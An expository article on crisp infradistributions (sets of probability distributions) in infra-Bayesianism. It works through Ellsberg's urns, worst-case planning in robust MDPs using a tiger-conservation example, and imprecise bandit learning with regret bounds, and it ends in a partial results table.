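# Crisp infradistributions: sets of probability distributions as hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism

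## Two urns: sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

A crisp infradistribution is a set of probability distributions that an agent uses where a textbook agent would use one. The agent values each option at the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set gives it. The name comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, but the concept is older. Researchers in imprecise probability, the branch of statistics and philosophy that studies beliefs too vague for exact numbers, call it a credal set. Kosoy and Appel treat each set as a hypothesis that specifies some features of the world and leaves the others open.

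The standard example is a pair of urns that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The second also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the subject doesn't know how many there are of each colour. The subject prices four bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random from each urn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) labels the bets A to D. Bet A pays $100 if the ball from the first urn is red, and bet B pays $100 if it is black. Bets C and D pay $100 for red and black, respectively, from the second urn. People usually give A and B the same price, and C and D the same lower price.

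No Bayesian can give these answers. A Bayesian has a prior, a single probability distribution over the possibilities, and values each bet at its expected payoff. If the prior gives red a probability of q in the unknown urn, then V_C = 100q and V_D = 100(1 − q), so V_C + V_D = 100 for any q. Likewise, V_A + V_B = 100. So at least one of C and D is worth 50 or more, and at least one of A and B is worth 50 or less, whereas the usual answers put both A and B above both C and D. Kosoy points out that this argument doesn't require symmetry between red and black and allows a different prior for each urn. Ordinary risk aversion wouldn't let a Bayesian give these answers either, because all four bets pay $100 or nothing, so a Bayesian ranks them only by the chance of winning.

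Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, so they are poor evidence of how common the pattern is. They do suggest that the pattern is not a mistake, since many respondents kept to their choices after Ellsberg showed them the conflict with the axioms of rational choice. L. J. Savage, who wrote those axioms, was still keeping to his choices when Ellsberg last asked.

Now suppose the subject allows every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 for the unknown urn, without treating any of them as more likely than the others. The worst case for bet C is 0.4, which makes it worth 40. The worst case for bet D is 0.6, which makes it worth 100(1 − 0.6) = 40. For the known urn, the only probability is 0.5, so A and B are worth 50 each. These four values, 50, 50, 40 and 40, match the ones people give. The values of C and D now sum to 80 because C is evaluated at 0.4 and D at 0.6.

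The description of the urn doesn't determine the bounds 0.4 and 0.6. Complete ignorance would give the interval [0, 1], on which bets C and D each have a worst-case expected payoff of 0. Ellsberg's own decision rule is one way to get the narrower interval. It takes a weighted average of the expected payoff under a best estimate and the lowest expected payoff under any distribution the subject finds reasonable. If the best estimate is 0.5 and has weight 0.8, and the subject finds every composition of the urn reasonable, bet C has a value of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40, the same as its worst-case expected payoff on [0.4, 0.6].

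Some vocabulary makes the example general. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities, only a range of possibilities. A credal set K is a closed convex set of probability distributions: it contains every mixture of its members and every limit of them. If f gives the payoff in each outcome, the lower expectation of f is

h(f) = the minimum, over all p in K, of E_p[f],

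where E_p[f] is the expected value of f under p. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose lower expectation is highest. With losses in place of rewards, the agent minimises the largest expected loss, and the rule becomes minimax.

Writers often describe the minimum as the move of an opponent, Nature, who sees the agent's choice and then picks the worst distribution in the set. Infra-Bayesian forum posts call this opponent Murphy. For Kosoy, the opponent is only a mathematical way to represent caution about the Knightian part of the uncertainty, and no actual adversary need exist. Nature picks only the distribution, and the ball is still drawn at random. If Nature could pick the outcome too, all four of Ellsberg's bets would rank equal, because each can pay nothing.

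The same rule applies to Ellsberg's other urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The credal set contains the distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) over red, black and yellow, for every λ between 0 and 2/3. A $100 bet on red has a lower expectation of about $33, and the same bet on black has a lower expectation of $0. If both bets also pay on yellow, "red or yellow" stays at about $33, since the urn may contain no yellow balls, while "black or yellow" rises to about $67, since 60 balls are always black or yellow. Maximin therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which is the most common pattern of answers that Ellsberg reports. This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that changing two options in the same way should never reverse the choice between them.

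### Properties of the lower expectation

Requiring the set of distributions to be closed and convex does not affect the agent's choices, because a set and its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it, give every option the same worst case. The expected payoff under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected payoffs under its ingredients, so adding mixtures cannot lower the worst case. Adding limits cannot lower it either, because the expected payoff under a limit is the limit of expected payoffs that are all at least as high as the worst case. For example, if a factory makes only urns with 40 red balls and urns with 60, the agent's set has two members, 0.4 and 0.6, but the agent values every bet on the next ball as if the set were the whole interval between them.

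Two different closed convex sets, however, give different worst-case values to at least one payoff. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, used this fact to show that an agent's preferences determine the set uniquely. Requiring the sets to be closed and convex therefore removes only duplicates.

The lower expectation also has a simple algebra. Take a fixed amount c and a scale a ≥ 0. Each distribution p has total probability 1, so E_p[c + af] = c + a·E_p[f]. Adding c moves all these expectations by the same amount, and multiplying by a non-negative a keeps them in the same order, so the distribution that minimises E_p[f] still gives the minimum. Hence

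h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for a ≥ 0.

If the agent pays $30 for bet C, the lower expectation is 40 − 30 = 10, and at double the stakes and double the price it is 20. The restriction on a matters because someone who sells bet C takes on the payoff −f, whose worst case is at 0.6, so h(−f) = −60 and not −40. The agent buys C for up to $40, sells it for at least $60, and does neither at prices in between. For a Bayesian, the two prices are equal.

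Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution crisp exactly when it satisfies this equation. The definition relies on a result that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already proved. Suppose a rule assigns a value to every payoff function and satisfies the equation. Suppose also that it values one payoff function at least as highly as another whenever the first is at least as good everywhere, and that it never values a sum of payoff functions below the sum of their separate values. Then the rule is the lower expectation of some closed convex set of distributions. An agent that values options this way therefore acts as though it had such a set, even if it has never considered one.

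Bets C and D are worth 40 each on their own, but together they pay $100 for certain, which is more than the sum of their separate values. An agent that may take only one bet can still get part of this gain by flipping a fair coin and taking C on heads and D on tails. Its expected payoff is ½ × 100q + ½ × 100(1 − q) = 50 for every q, so the flip guarantees an expected payoff of 50, where either bet alone guarantees 40. The agent still receives either $100 or nothing. A Bayesian never gains from such a flip, because the average of two expected payoffs cannot exceed the larger one. Ellsberg noted in a footnote to his questions that subjects free to choose the colour could toss a coin for it, and that this might change their answers.

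The trick works only if Nature cannot see the coin. If the urn's contents could depend on the flip, the worst case would be 0.4 red after heads and 0.6 after tails, and the value would drop back to 40. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the text by Diffractor (Appel's username) and Vanessa that launched the theory, has agents choose deterministically, partly because a private source of randomness is a strong assumption. An agent may still use a coin, but the coin is then part of the environment, and it may be biased or others may be able to inspect it.

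### From Knight to Walley

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk, which can be measured by numerical probabilities, from uncertainty, which cannot. He imagined two men in front of an urn of red and black balls, only one of whom knows the proportions. Knight thought that the other man, if he had to bet, would have to treat the two colors as equally likely. Ellsberg observed that Knight's distinction would then make little difference to what anyone does. Ellsberg found choices in which it does make a difference, and described the ignorant person's state of mind by the set of distributions that the evidence has not ruled out.

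In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), the philosopher Isaac Levi made convex sets of probabilities a general account of rational belief, and the word "credal" comes from his work. Unlike maximin, his decision rule first eliminates every option that isn't best under at least one probability in the set, and uses the worst case only to choose among the rest. If a subject must choose between bet C, bet D and a sure $45, and cannot flip a coin to decide, Levi's rule eliminates the $45 because every probability in [0.4, 0.6] makes either C or D worth at least $50. Maximin chooses the $45 because C and D are each worth only $40 in the worst case.

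Maximin goes back at least to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 recommended its loss version for cases in which the experimenter has no prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in a journal paper published in 1989, derived it from axioms about preferences. The classical independence axiom says that if you prefer one option to another, you also prefer it after both are mixed in equal proportion with any third option. Bets C and D show why this fails for a maximin agent, which is indifferent between them. Mixing each half-and-half with D turns C into a hedge worth 50 but leaves D at 40. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore required independence only for mixtures with a constant payoff, which provides no hedge. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. With the usual conditions of order, continuity and monotonicity,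 these axioms hold exactly when the agent maximises the lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of priors.

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley built a full theory of inference on the buying price in the example above. He called the highest price an agent would pay for a gamble its lower prevision. A coherent lower prevision is the lower expectation of a closed convex set of probabilities. At prices between the buying and selling prices, Walley let the agent have no preference about whether to trade.

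Infra-Bayesianism adopted the sets and the lower expectation, along with the complete ranking by maximin that Levi and Walley did not want. Using sets of probabilities does not require that ranking, and philosophers still dispute it, some because they find it too pessimistic. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, for instance, proposes that when an act is permissible according to some members of the set and impermissible according to others, it is indeterminate whether the agent may do it. Kosoy and Appel also use the set as a claim about the world, which a learner can find to be true or false, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler use it to summarise one person's preferences.

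### Partial truths about a complicated world

Kosoy came to the subject from the theory of machine learning. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began. She said the main novelty of the work was its link to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards. The problem was realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner that gives the true environment any positive probability will eventually predict its observations about as well as if it had known that environment from the start. This guarantee no longer holds if the learner gives the true environment probability zero.

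The mathematician Brittany Gelb gives a small example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. A learner assumes that a coin has some fixed unknown bias and that all biases are equally likely. After seeing k heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, this probability settles near 1/2, which is wrong about every flip but tolerable as a summary of the sequence. If the coin instead produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the run length each time, the learner keeps making errors, in longer and longer stretches. After the four heads, it has seen 5 heads in 7 flips and gives heads a probability of 2/3, just as eight tails begin. By the end of those tails, it gives tails a probability of about 0.65, just as sixteen heads begin.

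Kosoy and Appel hold that an agent in the real world is always in this position. It can use only hypotheses that it can compute, but the world contains the agent itself and much else that is harder to compute than anything the agent can run. A commenter on Gelb's post objected that a learner can identify a hypothesis without being able to run it. In the commenter's example, finding the largest clique in a graph (the largest group of mutually linked points) is hard in general, and so is finding the largest group with no links, but one question about a fully linked graph tells the two functions apart. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no hypothesis class that people could write down and an agent could feasibly learn will contain an exact description of the universe. The example does show that a function can be hard to compute but easy to learn, but it doesn't give the agent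 an exact model of its surroundings, which realizability requires.

A credal set can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, in an infinite sequence of bits, every other bit might be 0 while the rest follow no pattern that the agent could compute. The set of all distributions that give probability 1 to those zeros can be described in one line, and it contains the true distribution whatever the remaining bits are. An agent with this hypothesis will bet heavily on the zeros and pay nothing for a bet on any other bit. Averaging the set into one distribution would also assign definite probabilities to the patternless bits, and those may be badly wrong. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the more practical example of a household robot that can describe its own movements and the objects around it fairly well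 with ordinary probabilities, but needs a set of distributions to describe the behaviour of the people in the house.

Using sets of distributions as hypotheses weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because the true distribution must still lie in one of the agent's sets. A set wide enough to be sure of containing the truth may be too wide to be useful. For example, the set of all distributions contains every possible truth, but it guarantees the agent only the best worst-case outcome among its available choices.

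General infradistributions extend credal sets by attaching a scale and a fixed utility offset to each distribution. Kosoy and Appel needed these additions to update beliefs consistently. They now recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction to the theory over their own 2020 sequence, whose notation they call obsolete.

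## A tiger population: planning when probabilities are known only within bounds

Ellsberg's subjects make a single choice, but most agents act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. Gelb illustrates this with a conservation group that looks after a population of Sumatran tigers. Every year the group knows whether the tigers are extant or locally extinct. It then either manages the population by fighting poachers or does nothing and spends its money elsewhere.

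Extinction is permanent, whatever the group does. With management, poaching is low and the group can estimate the yearly extinction probability well, at 0.06. Without management, this probability depends heavily on how well connected the core subpopulations are, which is hard to measure and changes over time with factors such as the abundance of prey. The group thinks connectivity is between 25% and 50%, and its best estimates of the extinction probability at those two levels are 0.2 and 0.08. Its credal set for doing nothing therefore contains every extinction probability in [0.08, 0.2].

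The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a loss L(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ below 1, by which a loss shrinks for each step that it lies in the future. It also has a transition rule T(s, a), which gives a probability distribution over the next state. A supra-MDP differs only in the transition rule: T(s, a) is now a credal set over the next state. ("Supra" indicates that the agent counts losses, so that its worst case is a maximum.)

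The tiger hypothesis is true if the distribution of the next state is always in the relevant set. Without management, the probability of extinction may be 0.2 one year and 0.08 the next, and may depend on everything that has happened so far, as Appel and Kosoy also allow in their more general framework. After two years without management, the probability that the tigers are gone can therefore be anything from 1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

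Operations researchers study nearly the same models under the name "robust MDPs". Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces them to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Much of what follows holds in both fields.

### Working backwards from the last year

Gelb's example assigns no losses, so for illustration we assume a loss of 1 for each year without tigers, a loss of 0.1 for each year of management, and no discounting. In the final year there are no later years to protect, so the group does nothing. Its loss that year is 0 if the tigers are extant and 1 if they are extinct.

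One year earlier, the tigers are still extant. Managing costs 0.1 immediately and leaves a 0.06 chance of losing 1, for a total of 0.16. Doing nothing costs nothing at first, but in the worst case it leaves a 0.2 chance of losing 1, for a total of 0.20. The group therefore manages. A planner who replaced the interval with its midpoint, 0.14, would do nothing, since 0.14 is less than 0.16.

The same step works for any year. Let C(s, n) be the lowest worst-case loss that the agent can guarantee from year n onwards if it is then in state s. Then

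C(s, n) = the minimum, over actions a, of L(s, a) + γ · M(s, a, n),

where M(s, a, n) is the maximum, over all θ in T(s, a), of E_θ[C(s′, n + 1)], and s′ is the next state. Gelb's own formula leaves out the term L(s, a). Without it, managing would be free, and the group would compare 0.06 with 0.20.

One year earlier, extinction brings two years of loss, while survival brings a further worst-case loss of 0.16. The worst-case expected loss is 0.1 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.16 ≈ 0.37 with management and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.16 ≈ 0.53 without it. The midpoint planner would also manage, since its expected loss is about 0.35 with management and 0.40 without. With these losses, the two planners disagree only about the last decision that matters, because an earlier extinction brings enough loss to justify management even on the midpoint estimate.

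### Why crispness helps

Backward induction requires the agent to plan the rest of its life without looking up what it has already lost. Suppose it has lost ℓ in the first n years, and let F be its loss from then on, discounted back only to year n. Its total is ℓ + γⁿF. Lower expectations satisfy h(c + af) = c + a·h(f), and the largest expected loss, which can be written H, obeys the same equation. Hence

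H(ℓ + γⁿF) = ℓ + γⁿ·H(F).

Past losses and the discount factor come out of the worst case, and the policy that minimises H(F) is best whatever ℓ was.

General infradistributions can fail here because of their scales and offsets. Suppose there are two outcomes, x and y, and an option's value is the lower of its payoff at x and 0.5 plus half its payoff at y. An option that pays 0.5 at x and 0 at y is worth 0.5, which is better than an option that pays 0.45 at x and 0.5 at y, worth 0.45. But if the agent has already earned 0.4, adding that to every payoff makes the first option worth 0.7 and the second 0.85, so the second is better. This agent can't plan from the current state alone, because its earlier earnings change what it should do next.

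Each step of the recursion also requires the agent to find the worst distribution in a credal set. Expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so planning is efficient whenever the agent can efficiently maximise a linear function over each set. Polytopes (convex sets with finitely many corners) meet this condition because a linear function over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. For the tigers, the group only has to check 0.08 and 0.2. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, an operations-research paper that predates infra-Bayesianism, gave algorithms for sets described by finitely many linear inequalities. It recommended them for statistical confidence limits and likelihoods stated in ordinary language.

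A problem with no last year can't be solved by working backwards from the end. But when there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state, not on the date or the past. Kosoy and Appel's proof starts with any optimal policy. If at some time the agent drops the rest of that policy and switches to one that is optimal from its current state, the equation above shows that the worst-case loss cannot rise. Making this switch at time 0, then at time 1, and so on gives a stationary policy in the limit.

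With the illustrative losses and γ = 0.9, permanent extinction gives a total loss of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the group manages every year for as long as the tigers survive, its loss V satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.06 × 10 + 0.94V), so V is about 4.2. If it never manages, its worst-case loss is about 6.4. Managing every year is the best stationary policy, and therefore the best policy of any kind.

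### The game against Nature

A supra-MDP can also be read as a zero-sum game between the agent and Nature, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. At each step, both players see the current state, the agent acts, and Nature then chooses a distribution from T(s, a), as in the urn bets. If the credal sets are polytopes, Nature needs only their corners, so the game has finitely many moves at each turn.

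Grand-Clément uses this game to explain why the agent gains nothing from randomising. Unlike the coin flip between bets C and D, choosing an action at random doesn't hedge here, because Nature sees which action was picked before choosing the probabilities. In robust MDPs where Nature must commit to probabilities for all the actions in a state before the agent picks one, the best policy may have to randomise.

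Allowing the probabilities to vary from year to year also does not lower a stationary policy's guarantee. If the group never manages, the worst case is an extinction probability of 0.2 every year, so its guarantee would be the same if it knew that connectivity was constant but did not know its value.

The agent can plan without ever observing which distribution Nature picked. If it must learn the credal sets as it goes, it sees only the resulting states, so algorithms for learning to play unknown games of this kind also give regret bounds for supra-MDPs.

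### Merging the states of a larger model

The interval [0.08, 0.2] came from the habitat's connectivity, which the group could not observe. Suppose an ordinary MDP describes the habitat exactly, with one state for extinct tigers and many for extant tigers, each with its own level of connectivity. In each extant state, doing nothing has a single extinction probability, such as 0.2 at 25% connectivity or 0.08 at 50%. Now suppose we merge all the extant states into one. In each of the original distributions for doing nothing, we add up the probabilities of the next states that were merged. The credal set for doing nothing in the merged state is the closed convex hull of the resulting distributions, so here the extinction probability ranges from 0.08 to 0.2. Managing has an extinction probability of 0.06 in every extant state, so its extinction probability is still 0.06 after the merge.

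Any loss bound that the group proves for the merged model also holds in the full one. Whatever the group has seen so far, the true probability of extinction next year is an average of the values at different levels of connectivity, weighted by how likely each level is given the past, so it lies in the interval. The full model therefore behaves like one particular strategy of Nature's, and its expected loss is at most that of the worst strategy. Nature's choices must be able to depend on history because past events carry information about the hidden connectivity. The true extinction probability in the merged state may therefore change with those events, even though the full model is Markov.

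The argument assumes that merged states have the same losses. If they don't, we can assign the group the highest of those losses. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, put upper and lower bounds on both rewards and transition probabilities, and proposed their model partly to merge states in this way. Badings (2025) applies a related idea to control problems with infinitely many states, and shows that one can solve them by analysing a finite MDP with sets of transition probabilities.

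The guarantee can lead to a higher expected loss. If connectivity is 50%, doing nothing in the one-step problem has an expected loss of 0.08, but the group chooses to manage, which has an expected loss of 0.16. The group's expected loss never exceeds what it planned for, but here it is twice that of someone who could see the connectivity. A finer model with two or three levels of connectivity would narrow the intervals, provided that the group could tell the levels apart.

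### Crisp causal laws and hidden facts

Each of nature's strategies in the tiger problem is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any sequence of actions and observations. A policy and an environment together determine one probability distribution over complete histories. A set of environments therefore gives a set of distributions for each policy, and the function that maps each policy to the closed convex hull of its set is a crisp causal law. The tiger law gives a set with one member if the group always manages. If the group never manages, the law gives a large set, in which the probability of extinction within two years ranges from about 0.15 to 0.36.

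Crisp causal laws are the crisp hypotheses that an infra-Bayesian agent uses for reinforcement learning. Every supra-MDP generates one, but some laws do not come from any supra-MDP on the states that the agent can see. Grand-Clément gives an example. From a starting state, one of two actions always leads to a state with reward 1, and the other always leads to a state with reward 0. The agent then returns to the start. It doesn't know which action is the good one, but it knows that this never changes, so after a single try it can get the reward on every visit. A supra-MDP on the visible states cannot require the good action to stay the same. Nature could choose again after each action, so the agent's guaranteed reward would be zero.

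The missing fact can go into a hidden state. In a partially observed supra-MDP, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, and a credal set describes what it knows about the starting state. Every partially observed supra-MDP generates a crisp causal law, and every crisp causal law can be generated this way. In the construction, the hidden state consists of an environment compatible with the law and the history so far. The initial credal set contains every distribution over these environments. After Nature chooses from that set, the transitions are ordinary probabilities. Even a strategy by which Nature reacts to the agent year by year therefore counts as one initial choice from a large enough set of environments.

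With hidden facts of this kind, the efficient method does not work in general. The recursion takes the worst case separately for each state and action, so it relies on Nature being free to choose independently for each, a property called rectangularity in the robust MDP literature. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that recursions of this type work for every choice of rewards only if the set is rectangular. The weakest form of rectangularity requires independence between states but not between actions in the same state. Without any such structure, even finding the worst case of one fixed stationary policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. Non-rectangular sets still generate crisp causal laws, so tractable planning is a strong argument for crisp sets in supra-MDPs whose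 states the agent can see, but a much weaker one for crisp hypotheses in general.

A planner can always enlarge a set until it is rectangular. Any guarantee for the larger set also covers the smaller one, for the same reason that a bound still holds when states are merged. How much the enlargement weakens the guarantee depends on the problem. For the tigers it doesn't weaken it at all, because only one action has an uncertain outcome, but in the example with two actions it discards the only fact that made learning worthwhile.

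## Traffic lights and slot machines: learning when outcomes stay partly unpredictable

The conservation group knew its credal sets before it made any plans. An agent that doesn't know which sets are correct has to find out by acting. The simplest model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each of N rounds, the agent chooses an option, called an arm, and observes the outcome. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, whose mean the agent can estimate by averaging the rewards it receives. Kosoy replaces that distribution with a credal set over outcomes, so a hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. As with the tigers, Nature may pick a different member of the set in each round, after seeing the agent's choice.

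Kosoy's main example is a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. One road runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another runs from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. An arm consists of four durations: the green and red times of the residents' light at each intersection. The city wants to minimise drivers' total waiting time. It assumes that the expected number of leisure trips is the same every day, because residents want a constant amount of leisure, and that the expected traffic on the crossing road is also constant. It doesn't know either number. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable, because it may depend on the weather, the films on show or the light settings, which residents know before they leave. A hypothesis is therefore a pair of means, and its credal set contains every distribution of trips that has those means.

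If a light is green for g seconds and red for r, a driver meets red with probability r/(g + r) and then waits r/2 on average, so the average wait is r²/(2(g + r)). Kosoy gives no numbers, so suppose that every light must last between 20 and 60 seconds, that residents make 0.8 units of trips, and that the crossing road carries 0.05 units. If every light lasts 20 seconds, a driver waits an average of 5 seconds at each intersection. The crossing traffic meets two intersections, so the total wait is 0.8 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.5, however the residents split.

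Lengthening the residents' green to 40 seconds on only the beach road raises the worst case to about 4.9, because everyone may go to the cinema while the crossing traffic waits longer. Lengthening it on both roads lowers the worst case to 4.0, the best any setting can guarantee. If the crossing road carried 0.2 instead of 0.05, the same change would raise the total from 6 to 8. The city therefore has to learn the two means but never has to predict the split.

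### Regret against the maximin value

Let V be the maximin value of the correct hypothesis, the highest lower expectation that any arm has. An agent that knew the hypothesis could guarantee an expected total of N·V over N rounds. The regret of an agent that has to learn is

Regret(N) = N·V − the minimum, over Nature's strategies, of E[total reward],

where Nature may use only strategies that the hypothesis allows. The agent learns if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the traffic example, V is −4.0, and a city that leaves all its lights at 20 seconds has a regret of 0.5 a day for ever.

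The theory of adversarial bandits also allows for unpredictable rewards, but its benchmark is the best single arm in hindsight. Suppose everyone went to the beach every day. The best fixed setting in hindsight would have given the beach road 60 seconds of green and 20 of red, and the cinema road the reverse, for a total wait of 3.25. But the residents would have known about that setting and might all have gone to the cinema instead, which would have made the total 19.25. The city's records can't show which would have happened.

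Adversarial algorithms avoid this problem when there are few enough arms to try them all, or when each round's reward depends on the arm in a regular way, such as linearly. But the city has infinitely many arms, and its residents may abruptly change destination when a light passes some threshold. The hindsight benchmark is even harder to meet when the agent takes many actions in a row. Appel and Kosoy point to a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best action in hindsight has to grow exponentially with the number of steps. They therefore use the maximin value, a more modest target.

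An agent can do better than the benchmark set by a broad hypothesis when a narrower hypothesis is also true. Suppose the cinema has closed. The hypothesis that fixes only the two means is still true, and so is a narrower one on which nobody drives to the cinema. The best guaranteed wait is 4.0 under the broad hypothesis and 3.25 under the narrow one, so an agent with low regret on both must average a wait of about 3.25 or less. In general, as Appel and Kosoy note, an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns at least about the maximin value of the most favourable true hypothesis.

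### An optimistic algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), adapts a standard method for bandits. The agent keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that its observations have not ruled out, starting with all of them. It finds the hypothesis in this set with the highest maximin value and pulls that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly. Once the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially, the agent discards the hypotheses that don't fit that average and starts again with the most optimistic one left.

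Optimism works here because, as long as the true hypothesis is still in the set, the chosen one has a maximin value at least as high. If the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the agent earns at least about that value. If they don't, the agent can discard it, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the set becomes very small.

The city would begin by acting as though there were almost no traffic. After τ days, its average count of leisure trips would typically be within about 1/√τ of the true mean, in suitable units, because the expected total is the same every day even if the distribution changes. The city doesn't need the average number of beach trips to converge, and it might never do so.

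Kosoy proves that the regret of IUCB grows no faster than √N, up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on regret per round. The coefficient of √N grows with the square of the number of dimensions that describe the hypotheses. It also depends on the angle at which the credal sets meet the edge of the space of possible outcomes. When that angle is shallow, an average outcome can nearly fit a hypothesis and still be far from every outcome the hypothesis allows.

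The bound improves to a multiple of ln N when the hypotheses have a positive gap. The gap concerns cases where the best arm under a false, optimistic hypothesis is a bad choice under the true one. It is the smallest distance, over all such cases, between the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm. If the gap is positive, Nature can't choose outcomes that conceal the agent's mistake for long. However, the ln N bound has a large coefficient. For a repeated zero-sum game, the coefficient grows as the number of pairs of actions to the power 17/3, which is about 250,000 when each player has three actions. If we ignore the other constants, the standard √N bound for adversarial bandits is the better guarantee until the game has lasted well over a trillion rounds.

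IUCB also requires each credal set to be defined by equations, such as "the expected number of leisure trips is 0.8". The equations can fix conditional probabilities too. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. One symptom has a stable probability given the doses, another has a stable probability given the doses and the other symptoms, and a third follows no pattern anyone understands.

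The interval [0.08, 0.2] for the tigers doesn't qualify, because it is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy shows that inequalities can make learning very slow. In one family of problems, each hypothesis limits the average outcome to one side of a plane in D dimensions, and the agent has to find the right direction among infinitely many. For problems close to these, regret over N rounds must grow at least about as fast as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). With D = 21, that is N^0.9, so the regret per round hardly falls. A wrong guess adds a lot of regret, and the outcome Nature then chooses may rule out only directions close to that guess. With few arms, the problem disappears, because an adversarial bandit algorithm can try each one.

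The need for equations is also why the city has to count trips as well as measure the total wait. If an agent observes only its reward, an equation for the expected reward either fixes that value, which gives an ordinary bandit, or leaves it completely open. Equations for other features of the reward distribution, such as the expected square of the reward, allow cases in between.

### From single choices to sequences

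Learning is harder when actions have lasting effects. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the agent's first move sends it permanently to heaven or hell. The move that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no policy has low regret in both, and the pair is not learnable. Tiger extinction is a similar trap, because a group that stopped managing the tigers to measure the extinction probability might lose them before it had an answer.

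Appel and Kosoy avoid such traps by dividing time into episodes and returning the agent to a starting state after each one. A policy for a whole episode then counts as one arm, and everything that happens during the episode counts as one outcome. This lets them treat bandits and episodic reinforcement learning together.

The main tool is a robust version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which earlier researchers developed for hypotheses that are single distributions. It measures how much regret an agent may have to accept while it still can't tell its hypotheses apart. Given an estimate of how the environment responds to each action, the agent looks for a way to randomise its actions that keeps regret low on every hypothesis those actions would not distinguish from the estimate. High regret on a hypothesis does no harm if the agent's actions would quickly show that the hypothesis is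 false. The coefficient is the regret that remains under the best randomisation.

Distinguishing between credal sets is asymmetric, because a wide set allows the behavior of any distribution inside it, while a single distribution doesn't allow everything the wide set does. Appel and Kosoy therefore count a hypothesis as close to the estimate when the estimate lies almost inside the hypothesis's set. They also replace the sharp cutoff between close and distant hypotheses with a gradual one, because the sharp cutoff gave no guarantee for hypotheses just beyond it. Their upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but they determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as a power of time with an exponent below 1.

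For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order H√(S³AT), compared with H²∛(SAT²) for the best earlier bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with S, so it is smaller only once T exceeds about S⁷A/H⁶. With 5 actions and 10 steps, this threshold is about 50 episodes for 10 states and 500 million for 100 states. For the linear bandits Kosoy studied, the new method reduces the dependence on dimension from quadratic to linear, which removes a weakness Kosoy had listed as an open problem.

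These bounds measure only how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation. The 2025 algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order √T with a coefficient polynomial in H, S and A. One efficient algorithm for zero-sum games comes close, but its agent must see the opponent's moves. When the opponent is Nature, the agent would have to observe things like the distribution from which today's traffic was drawn.

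### Simulations with a hidden trap

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. They tested the agents on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has predicted, and on a bandit with a trap. One arm of the bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents don't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000, which is absent in a safe world.

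All the agents gave the two arms equal chances of being the better one. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The greedy agents always pulled the arm that currently looked best by their own standard.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
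|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
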